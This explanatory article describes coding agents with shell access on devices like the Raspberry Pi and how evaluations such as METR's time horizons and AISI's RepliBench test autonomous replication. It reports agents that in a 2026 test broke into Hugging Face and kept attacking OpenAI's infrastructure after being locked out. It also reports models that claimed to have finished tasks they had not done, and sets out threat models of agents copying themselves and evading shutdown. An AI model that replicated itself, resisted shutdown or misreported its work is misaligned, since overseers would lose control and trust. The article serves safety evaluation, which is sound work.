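# Could a code-writing chatbot with a shell and its own hardware become dangerous? What capability evaluations test and show

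## How a chatbot comes to act on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and runs in a loop, so it can take many actions towards a goal instead of answering a single question. A coding agent's main tool is the command line, which lets it do nearly everything the computer's owner can do at the keyboard. People run such agents on laptops, rented servers and single-board computers like the Raspberry Pi, which is cheap, roughly the size of a bank card, and runs a full operating system. AI developers and outside researchers test these systems, partly to learn whether a model with this much access could do serious harm without anyone directing it.

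The model inside an agent is the same kind of model that answers questions in a chat window. It consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed, and it only turns one piece of text into another. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), which describes how OpenAI connects its models to a computer, explains that when engineers speak of a model "using a tool", the model only proposes the use and cannot carry it out. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, likewise says that Claude models without tools can only respond with text.

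If a chatbot writes a program that wipes a disk, nothing happens to the disk until someone copies the program out of the chat window and runs it on a computer. In an agent, an ordinary piece of software called the harness does this instead.

### The loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to follow a task through it. Suppose the owner of a Raspberry Pi tells the agent that the disk is full and asks it to clear some space.

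1. The harness assembles a prompt. It puts together some standing instructions, a description of each available tool, a note of the folder in which the agent is working, and the owner's request.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, and the model returns text. That text is either a message for the owner or a request to run a command. Here it is a command that lists the biggest folders on the disk.
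3. The harness passes the command to the shell, the text interface through which people give commands to an operating system. The operating system carries it out exactly as if the owner had typed it.
4. The shell prints a result: say, 11 GB in a folder named "old_backups", 6 GB in system logs and 3 GB in leftover installation files. The harness adds this result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing to the model again.
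5. The model returns another command, perhaps one that deletes the installation files. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model returns a message with no command in it, such as "I freed 9 GB."

One request can set off hundreds of these commands, as Bolin notes. The model retains nothing between commands. It appears to remember earlier ones because the harness sends back an ever longer transcript.

If the folder "old_backups" held the only copy of the owner's photographs, the model's next command would delete them. In a chat window, the same mistake would have been bad advice, which the owner might have followed but might also have caught on seeing the folder's name. In the loop, nobody has to read the command before it runs, and the shell has no recycle bin. The transcript wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because a successful deletion normally prints nothing and the next disk check would show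 11 GB more free space, as the owner requested.

Two ordinary features of harnesses make a slip like this easier. Xu and colleagues explain that the harness in OpenAI's system can cap a command's output to save space in the prompt, keeping the beginning and end and dropping the middle. A list of several thousand files could then omit the photographs. The harness also replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary when the transcript nears its maximum length. Anthropic warns users that this may lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation, which could include one like "Leave my photographs alone".

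Harnesses also include safeguards. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before the model edits it, so the owner can undo the edit, but these copies cover only file changes and cannot reverse the agent's actions on a remote database or website. In its manual permission mode, the owner must approve each file edit and shell command. In its automatic mode, a program called a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as risky, without asking the owner. OpenClaw, open-source agent software that many hobbyists install on their own machines, is less restrictive by default. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, it runs commands without approval prompts by default when it has a single trusted operator. Its developers describe this as an intentional choice for convenience, not a vulnerability. On such an installation, a command from the model to delete the photographs would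 run without the owner's approval.

### What the account allows

How much a wrong command can destroy depends on which account runs it. The Raspberry Pi's operating system is a form of Linux, which separates ordinary users from an administrator account called root. An ordinary user can change their own files but not the system's, while root can read, change or delete anything on the machine. Ordinary users can run a single command as root by typing "sudo" before it.

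*A security update for Raspberry Pi OS* explains that the system always let ordinary users run commands as root with `sudo` without a password, until version 6.2 began asking for one by default in April 2026. The update does not change existing installations. Owners of new ones can switch the password off again, and after a correct password the system does not ask again for five minutes. If a board was set up before that release and never changed, an agent with an ordinary account can therefore still run commands as root by putting `sudo` in front of them.

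With root, an agent can read every user's files and stored passwords, replace system programs, install software that starts whenever the board does, and alter the logs that would show what it did. But it can reach much of what matters on a small board without root. According to *Raspberry Pi*, OpenClaw's installation guide for the board, OpenClaw keeps its login profiles and records of past sessions in a folder owned by the ordinary account it runs under. The agent's commands can therefore reach any service those logins open.

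The board is also on the home network and may have other equipment wired to it. *Set up OpenClaw on your Raspberry Pi* suggests having an agent switch the house lights at sunset, scan the network every ten minutes for unfamiliar devices, photograph parcels with an attached camera, or read a soil sensor every hour and run a water pump for three seconds when the soil is dry. The last job uses the board's pins, small metal contacts that take readings from sensors and switch other equipment on and off. A wrong number that would only be a typing error in a chat window could leave the pump running.

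An agent can act on computers other than the one it runs on, but only if it has logins for them. In *Turn your Raspberry Pi into an AI agent with OpenClaw*, a staff member at Raspberry Pi describes giving an agent on one board the login details of a second board and asking it to build a photo booth for a wedding. The agent logged in, wrote the files, built a web page and set up a Wi-Fi hotspot and an administrator's page. This took a couple of hours, and he typed no code. None of it is alarming, since he had asked for all of it.

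The company recommends running agents on a separate board to keep them away from the email and saved passwords on a person's main computer. A reader commented under the photo booth article that the board is still on the home Wi-Fi, which the household also uses for banking. The reader has a point, since a separate board protects the files on the main computer but does much less to protect everything else on the network.

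### Where the model runs

People often talk about "an AI running on a Raspberry Pi", and the phrase covers two quite different arrangements.

In the remote arrangement, the board runs only the harness. Each prompt travels over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs on the provider's machines, and the reply travels back. OpenClaw recommends this set-up. A board costing $35 to $80 is enough for it because the board does little more than pass text along and run commands. In the local arrangement, the model's weights are on hardware the owner controls, and no prompt has to leave the building. The harness can be the same program in both cases. Bolin mentions that users can change the address to which Codex sends its prompts, so someone watching the commands on the screen might not be able to tell which arrangement was in use.

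The difference becomes clear when somebody wants to stop the model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got an answer at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time and an error at 9:59. General access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

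Any agent that depended on Fable 5 alone would have stopped within those two minutes, wherever its board was. Cutting off the model is therefore a real control, and it took under five hours from the order to the error message. But Anthropic's other models kept working, and the sample configuration in OpenClaw's guide names a main model from one company and a fallback from another, so losing a provider need not stop the agent. Programs that the agent has already written and started would also keep running without the model. A watering schedule, for example, would still run the pump every hour.

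None of this applies to model weights stored on a user's own machine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download and then modify without restriction. The developer cannot recall it after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, points out that users can also get round the built-in safeguards with further training or with prompts designed to defeat them. Whoever has the machine can still turn it off, but no company can do so remotely.

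Memory and speed limit the local arrangement. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 4 GB, which is all the memory of a smaller Raspberry Pi 5. A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 GB. OpenClaw tells users not to run models on the board, because even small ones are too slow to be useful. Raspberry Pi describes fully offline use but concedes that local models may not match the large remote ones. The memory figures support OpenClaw's advice for the strongest models. But a bigger computer in the next room can hold the weights and take prompts over the home network, and the provider has no more control over that computer than over the board.

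### Can it, would it, and would anything stop it

Researchers need separate tests for what a model can do and what it tends to do. A capability evaluation measures the first, with testers telling the model to try and helping it do well. A propensity evaluation measures the second, when nobody has asked the model to do harm. In the full-disk example, a researcher could test capability by asking for 10 GB of free space and checking whether the model delivers it. To test propensity, the researcher could put photographs in a badly named folder and record whether the model checks the folder's contents before deleting it.

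*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from several AI companies, universities and policy institutes, already made this distinction. It paired tests for dangerous capabilities with "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model is inclined to use those capabilities for harm. The two also need different scoring. More capability never makes a model fail a task, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong. An agent asked to clear a disk also fails if it is too cautious to delete anything. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper limit instead of a single level of difficulty.

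Both kinds of test usually take place in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, devices and networks an agent can reach. People also use sandboxes for everyday work. The system that Xu and colleagues describe runs its commands in a sealed-off workspace on OpenAI's servers, with its own files and restricted internet access.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats capability and tendency as the two conditions for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The systems must be able to undermine human control and be disposed to do so. The report attributes disagreement among experts partly to a third factor, how people will deploy the systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites earlier work that examined such external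 factors separately: an agent's permissions, the tools it can use and the setting in which it runs. The same review criticizes many evaluations for publishing performance figures without connecting them to the risk.

For an agent with a shell, this depends on three questions. The first is whether the model can string together the dozens or hundreds of correct commands that a serious harm would take. The second is whether it would do so without being asked. Carelessness counts here, since losing the photographs required no aim beyond tidying the disk. The third is whether anything would stop it, such as an approval prompt, an account without root, a sandbox or a provider who switches off the model. A firm "no" to either of the first two, or a firm "yes" to the third, would be enough to prevent the harm. But the answers are not independent, because a barrier on the agent's own machine consists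 of files and settings, which a model skilled with a shell could change if it had root.

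## The argument that such an agent could become dangerous

An agent with a shell could cause serious harm because a person tells it to, because it makes a mistake or oversteps its task, or because it pursues an aim that nobody gave it. These routes require very different abilities. The photographs were lost through a single wrong command, but an agent trying to stay running against its owner's wishes would have to carry out many steps correctly.

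### Three routes to harm

A model with no bad tendencies of its own can still do harm if it is skilled and obeys a person who directs it to. A criminal could tell an agent to break into strangers' computers and leave it to work. The model may refuse, and its provider may close the account, but neither would do much to stop a criminal who has an open-weight model and has trained the refusals out of it. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), even people with few resources may soon be able to release agents that copy themselves from machine to machine.

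Harm by mistake requires much less. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds reported agent incidents offline, each alongside a control version without the suspected cause. Most of the incidents that did real damage involved no attacker, only an agent that missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. The system reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 replications, and agents built on five current models repeated the original mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. Those rates probably overstate how often agents go wrong in everyday work, because they come from situations in which an agent had already failed. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm with all five models, but someone has to anticipate the hazard to write the warning.

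An agent can also overstep a limit its owner set at the start if the harness drops that instruction when summarising a long transcript. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents doing long tasks, explains that safety instructions are easily lost this way because a summary that keeps what is useful for the task can leave out a prohibition that hasn't mattered yet.

An agent pursuing an aim of its own would have to meet the most requirements to become dangerous. It would have to keep that aim through many commands, have the skill to carry it out, and get past anyone who tried to stop it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* concedes that current systems may have no lasting motivation to copy themselves, and that this route faces barriers that a deliberately released agent does not. The worry is that an owner who notices a mistake can normally turn the agent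 off and repair the damage, but might notice too late if the agent were working to stay on.

### Copies outside anyone's control

Turning off a machine stops an agent only if no copy is running elsewhere. In 2023 the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became the research organisation METR, gave the ability to make and sustain such copies a name, "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined it by four things that a system would have to do without help:

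- make money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The definition doesn't include the ability to steal the weights from the developer. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a leak or theft, when the system might already have access to its weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights from the day of release.

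Their argument is mainly that the maximum damage becomes hard to estimate. Testers can estimate what one agent might do in one run, but not easily what thousands or millions of copies might do over years. The copies could spend their income on making more copies, train themselves further, or work on a particular dangerous skill such as designing biological weapons. Even crude crimes like blackmail would do serious harm at that scale. This holds whether the copies are following a criminal's orders or pursuing their own aims.

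Replication therefore enlarges some other danger, and a system could be able to replicate without posing much of that danger. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, acknowledges that some systems might spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm. The agents of 2023 were not close to spreading, since they completed only the easiest of twelve test tasks.

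AI companies took up the idea under other names. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) identifies it in OpenAI's "model autonomy" and DeepMind's "self-proliferation", which differ in scope but both include self-replication. Earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication as a capability that called for safeguards.

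METR returned to the subject in 2024 with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. In a later evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR summarised the threat as AI systems that can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and evade attempts to shut them down. These conditions depend on each other, because the agent needs income to keep renting computers, computers to hold its copies, and copies to survive a single successful shutdown.

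METR doubted that OpenAI's models would meet these conditions soon. It put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model completed about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person that long. An aggressive extrapolation of the trend gave about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, and METR considered even 20 hours too little for rogue replication. It also thought that test scores overstated the agents' abilities. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Police and fraud investigators would also work against a rogue agent, and no programming test includes such opposition. METR called the threat "very unlikely" over the following six months, barring a sudden break in the trend. Those six months are over, so the forecast doesn't cover the models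 of late 2026, but the point about opposition still holds.

### An agent that pays its own bills

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), by Qu, Zhao and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, examines the finances of such an agent more closely. It defines a "self-sovereign" agent as one that works without real-time oversight, obtains and spends its own resources, moves or copies itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and changes its methods when conditions change.

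They describe steps towards this. An ordinary agent stops when its owner closes the program or cancels its logins. An agent that earns its own money no longer needs its owner's, but it still stops if the company hosting it deletes its server. It can survive that by copying itself to other hosts. If it can also rewrite its own tools and strategies, it may keep going after a website changes its rules or it loses a source of income.

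The agent pays for itself when its expected revenue at least equals its costs, which Qu and colleagues break down into running the model, paying for other tools, renting servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. It persists as a population when new working copies appear faster than defenders remove old ones. For example, the population dies out if each copy takes ten days to set up another and survives for only five, but grows if each takes five days and survives for ten. Either rate can change over time, since a larger population gives defenders more copies to find.

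It is unclear whether agents can earn enough to cover their running costs. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that reportedly published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, and a model whose developer reports running costs of roughly a dollar an hour. An agent running day and night at that price would cost about $168 a week, leaving about $32 for everything else. But the income and the cost belong to different systems, the income figure comes from a LinkedIn post, and one week's earnings don't show that the income would last. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the work to a professional standard.

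Holding and spending money would be easier. Whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the funds without having to show a bank a passport, and some sellers of model access and server time accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues expect developers to begin by sharing wallets with their agents, because the developers want the profits. A shared wallet also lets the developer withdraw the money the agents need to keep running.

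The agents in the paper pursue goals set by a developer, and the paper assumes that models keep following instructions. An obedient agent could still become dangerous. For example, someone might tell an agent to earn money and then lose interest, and the agent might find that spam or phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords) earns more than honest work. A harmless experiment would then have become a fraud that nobody is supervising.

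Qu and colleagues answer the objection that cloud companies and governments would stop such agents by arguing that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". This is a large concession, because how much harm the agents do depends on how common they are, and a handful of survivors that can barely pay for their servers would be only a nuisance. The researchers reply that early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) also looked marginal at first.

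In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. ITWeb, a South African technology publication, pointed out that the agents were not self-sovereign, because they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power. But they were persistent. After Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, they attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and continued until 19 July. This weakens the judgement in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, that agents lacked the capacity for sustained autonomous operation. ITWeb also argues that only a few purchases separate such agents from self-sovereign ones. Qu and colleagues are more cautious, and their position is stronger, because an agent with a wallet and a server account still has to do work that people will pay for, week after week, without an early error spoiling what follows.

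### Why writing the code is not enough

A model can write a program to rent a server and install software on it in a single reply. Getting the program to run successfully is harder, because the model wrote it without having inspected the server. A folder may have a different name, or the disk may be full. One of the 2023 agents was asked to make sure that its own harness always restarted after a crash. It guessed the harness's location wrong, then ran a command that would have shut the harness down if it had been on that machine.

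Sometimes a step goes wrong without any visible sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which failures tended to start early, usually with a mistaken belief about the situation, and to become visible only late.

Other steps depend on people and companies. Cloud providers ask for payment and often proof of identity, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also singles out these checks as an obstacle for models that can already do many of the other replication steps. While an agent waits for a provider to approve an account, a bank may cancel the card or an administrator may notice the traffic. Methods that worked before may also fail once defenders respond.

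#### The arithmetic of a long plan

If a plan has twenty necessary steps and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one, its chance of completing the whole plan is about 12% (0.9²⁰). If the same agent, with no added skill, can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole plan succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

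If p is the chance of success at each step, the chance of completing N steps is pᴺ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) solves this for the number of steps at which the chance of success drops to some level s. That number is ln s / ln p, which rises steeply as p approaches 1.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Longest plan with at least an even chance |
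|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 6 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 692 steps |

If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, it can complete plans about ten times as long with the same chance of success, even though its score on a test of single steps rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

The increase from 12% to 82% assumes that the agent notices every failure, that failures do no lasting damage, and that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. If the agent notices only half of its failures, the plan succeeds 32% of the time. If it notices every failure and one in five is irreversible, for example because it locks the account, the plan succeeds 57% of the time.

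Second attempts also tend to fail more often than first ones, because whatever caused the first failure is usually still there. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that file edits by an early coding agent built on GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after an edit had failed. If a retry has a 57.2% chance of success, the twenty-step plan succeeds 42% of the time.

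#### Whether real agents follow it

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant failure rate fits agents' results on METR's research-engineering tasks well. Ord measures task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps, so each agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the rule predicts 80% success on tasks of about 52 minutes. METR measured around 30 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 80 minutes, which is too wide to show whether the rule is right.

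Other data fit the assumption of independent errors less well. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, where independent errors would have predicted 33%. Across all ten models in the study, however, the average fell from 76% to 51%, while the same calculation predicts about 34%. The calculation therefore overestimates some models' success and underestimates others', presumably because they differ in how well they recover from errors.

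*The Horizon Gap* treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption, not a confirmed law. The survey's alternative is that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, and researchers can't yet predict which. That pattern would make danger harder to judge than a steady decline would, because a good average could hide a few disastrous runs.

A low success rate is also less reassuring when an agent can easily make many attempts. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 72% chance of producing at least one success. But copies of one model share its weaknesses, so all ten may get stuck at the same identity check. The first few failures may also alert the defenders.

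The unreliability that makes a long criminal plan likely to fail also makes an ordinary long job more likely to delete something by accident. An agent that gets 99.9% of its commands right will make at least one mistake in 63% of runs of a thousand commands, though most such mistakes are harmless.

### Malware already spreads without AI

A sceptic can accept all of this and still ask what AI adds, since self-copying malware is already a routine problem. A worm, a program that copies itself across a network, needs no income and no AI model, and it can run on almost any computer it infects. A copy of an AI agent does nothing on a new machine unless it has a login to a remote model or enough memory to run a local one. If the agent rents its computers, it stops when it can no longer pay for them. A large population of agents would also have to buy a great deal of computing power, and sellers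 can check large purchases more easily than police can trace many small frauds.

A worm, however, can exploit only the weaknesses that its programmer foresaw. Once owners repair those, it stops spreading until a person writes a new version. An agent could examine an unfamiliar system and look for another way in, so the same repairs might only delay it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* adds that an agent could change its behaviour to avoid detection and keep its access while defenders were trying to remove it.

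But the agent can adapt only while it has access to a model. A provider can cut off a remote model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and a local one needs far more powerful machines than a worm does. *The Closing Window* says it is very likely that even a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster of computers that nobody monitors. A population of such agents would still depend on a limited number of large machines, so it should be easier to find than an ordinary worm if somebody is checking those machines.

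## Tests of separate skills

Releasing an agent to see whether it would spread across the internet is unsafe, so researchers divide the task into skills, such as renting a server or keeping a program running on it, and test each skill on a machine they control. METR has done much of this work, as has the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

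### From a threat to a set of tasks

Testers start from a threat, in this case an agent that copies itself to computers nobody supervises. AISI breaks the threat down with a method adapted from safety engineering, fault tree analysis. An engineer using it on an aircraft writes the crash at the top of a page, writes below it whatever would have to happen for the crash to occur, and does the same for each of those items until they are small enough to check. For replication, AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, has four items below the top:

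- obtaining the model's weights;
- obtaining money or computing power;
- installing the agent on new machines;
- keeping access to those machines while people try to regain control.

Dividing these further gave AISI 20 families of tasks.

The results can more easily show that a model can't replicate than that it can. A model that lacks a necessary skill can't replicate, but one that has every skill may still fail to combine them, and AISI doesn't claim otherwise. Failing a test is reassuring only if the skill it measures is necessary. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights, and one that pays in cryptocurrency may never have to pass a bank's identity check.

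Testing each skill requires tasks. In their 2023 study, Kinniment and colleagues wrote four sets of instructions for each task. The first set goes to the model, whose task might be to install GPT-J, a small open-weight model, on a rented server and confirm that it can produce text. The second covers the testers' preparation, which in this case means giving the agent an account with Amazon's cloud service. The third lists which of the agent's actions a human supervisor should intercept and simulate, and the fourth gives the supervisor the criteria for success, partial success and failure. In a task to list the ten most-read articles on the BBC's website, any correct title from the news home page counted as partial success.

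The ready-made account matters because agents at the time often failed to open accounts on their own. If the agent had got stuck on the sign-up page, the testers would have learned nothing about whether it could install a model. But an agent can therefore pass the task without being able to open an account unaided.

The agent works on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which testers can wipe after each run. Some tasks also involve outside companies, such as payment processors and cloud providers. AISI simulates these where it can, so that an agent practising how to obtain money doesn't take real money from anyone.

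### Getting the model to try

When an agent fails a test, the model may lack the skill, or it may have refused, used its tools incorrectly or run out of budget. Testers try to rule out those other explanations through elicitation, which means choosing prompts, tools, a budget and training to bring out the model's best performance.

Models often refused to continue with tasks in 2023. Kinniment and colleagues saw two kinds of refusal. Sometimes the model objected on ethical grounds, and sometimes it wrongly wrote that a language model can't do things like open an account with a phone service. Because the aim was to find out what the agents could do, a supervisor replaced the refusal with a sentence of agreement and let the model continue, without adding any hint about what to do next. One run needed ten of these edits, about 6% of the agent's actions.

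Training can also improve an agent's results on tasks it wasn't trained for. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more of the study's 12 tasks than an earlier version. Between the two versions, OpenAI trained the model to be more helpful and less harmful, which has little to do with replication. Each agent attempted each task only once, so part of the difference may be luck.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page METR updates as it tests new models, sets out a more systematic procedure. The testers first choose a harness and fix avoidable failures on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger set, kept separate so that they can't adjust the harness to the tasks that count. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. They also look for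 cheating, such as satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the work.

Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while a small token allowance or a broken task makes it look less capable. Testing a model takes at least a week or two, and METR doesn't test every model. In May 2026 its list had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so its chart was missing some of the strongest models.

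### One success in ten attempts

Testers often report a score called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a pass@10 of 50% on a task succeeds on only about 7% of its attempts. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so the success rate for a single attempt is 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or 0.067.

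| Success on each attempt | At least one success in ten (pass@10) | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | under 0.001% |
| 7% | 52% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 89% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |

Suppose replication required four skills in a row and an agent had a 7% chance of succeeding at each. With one attempt per skill, it would complete all four in about one run in 50,000. With ten attempts per skill, and if it could always recognise a success, that would rise to about one run in 16.

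Real attempts at a task are less independent than the formula assumes. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was therefore about 50%, for which the formula gives a pass@10 of 99.9%. But more attempts would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results, so the real figure would probably be closer to two thirds.

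### Twelve tasks in 2023

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Anthropic's Claude. The simplest could only run commands. The others could also browse the web and delegate parts of a job to new agents that started with an empty transcript. They ran each agent on 12 tasks, for 48 runs in total.

The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to obtaining a student's university login by phishing. The student had agreed to take part, and the supervisors were to intercept any email. The researchers chose tasks they considered easier than replication, reasoning that an agent able to replicate in the real world would pass most or all of them.

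The phishing attempt took more than a hundred actions. The agent researched a different person with the target's name and drafted an email based on what it found. It built a fake login page from its own written summary of the real one, and the result was unconvincing. It then tried to rent web space, using an invented email address instead of the one it had been given. It gave up on one company after meeting a security check, and on another company's site it kept clicking on the wrong part of the page.

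On the harder tasks, the agents often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they couldn't recover when something went wrong. Kinniment and colleagues would not rule out that the next generation of agents could replicate themselves, because better harnesses, further training or larger models could each change the result.

The researchers also ran each task only once, with the models set to choose the most probable continuation each time. That setting makes results easier to reproduce, but a single run doesn't show how often more varied attempts would have succeeded. An agent with a 7% chance of completing a task would very likely have been recorded as failing it.

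### RepliBench

AISI's tests two years later were broader and allowed repeated attempts. They contain 86 tasks in 20 families, though AISI's summary also gives the number of tasks as 65. One task is to open an account with Amazon's cloud service, which includes passing simulated email and text-message checks. Another is to move a model's weights to a different server past security measures of varying strength. AISI tested seven leading models.

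The best model had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when only the hardest version of each was counted. A pass@10 of 50% on a single task can mean success on one attempt in fifteen, so these counts include tasks the model may have managed only occasionally. Even so, the 2025 models showed many of the skills that the 2023 agents lacked. They navigated cloud providers' websites, rented servers of a suitable size and handled cryptocurrency payments. They also had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money.

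No model passed a simulated identity check, which required a photograph of an invented person and a matching identity document. The models also struggled to get model weights past realistic defences and to set up, from scratch, copies of an agent that would keep running reliably.

Some of these failures are more reassuring than others. AISI expected results on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out since the tests. Some agents wouldn't need to pass such a check or steal weights, but every replicating agent would have to set up copies that keep running.

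Some failures may have had little to do with skill. Some models reported finishing tasks when they had taken no action, stopped early despite instructions to continue, or left out parts of a task that seemed ethically doubtful. Others noticed that their surroundings were simulated, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and then refused to continue. Such a model can score low on a task it could have done. Other tasks were probably too easy because the simulated cloud provider had no fraud department.

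AISI later reported that success on its replication-related tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But models can improve faster at separate steps than at the whole task. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps of replication but struggled with the entire sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

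### How METR measures a time horizon

RepliBench scores are hard to compare with scores on other tests, because each task family has its own difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which provides a common scale. The usual figure is the 50% horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts a job made up of a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A large fraud may consist of the same short task repeated on thousands of victims, so an agent wouldn't need a long horizon to carry it out.

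To measure a horizon, METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

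METR then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b is a number that sets how steeply success falls, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

When t equals h, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)ᵇ must equal one quarter, so the task must be shorter than h by a factor that depends on b.

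On METR's original set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, repeats METR's 80% figure. These values imply that b is about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

Extending the curve to a 99% chance gives tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The half-minute figure is therefore rough, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. The owner who wants to keep the photographs needs an agent that is right far more than half the time.

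### How firm the horizons are

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, rose by 11%. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models were the same, so these changes give an idea of how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks.

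Older models' horizons moved down and newer models' moved up, so the trend became steeper. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. At those rates, horizons grow a little under fivefold and nearly sevenfold a year, respectively. METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical method that March.

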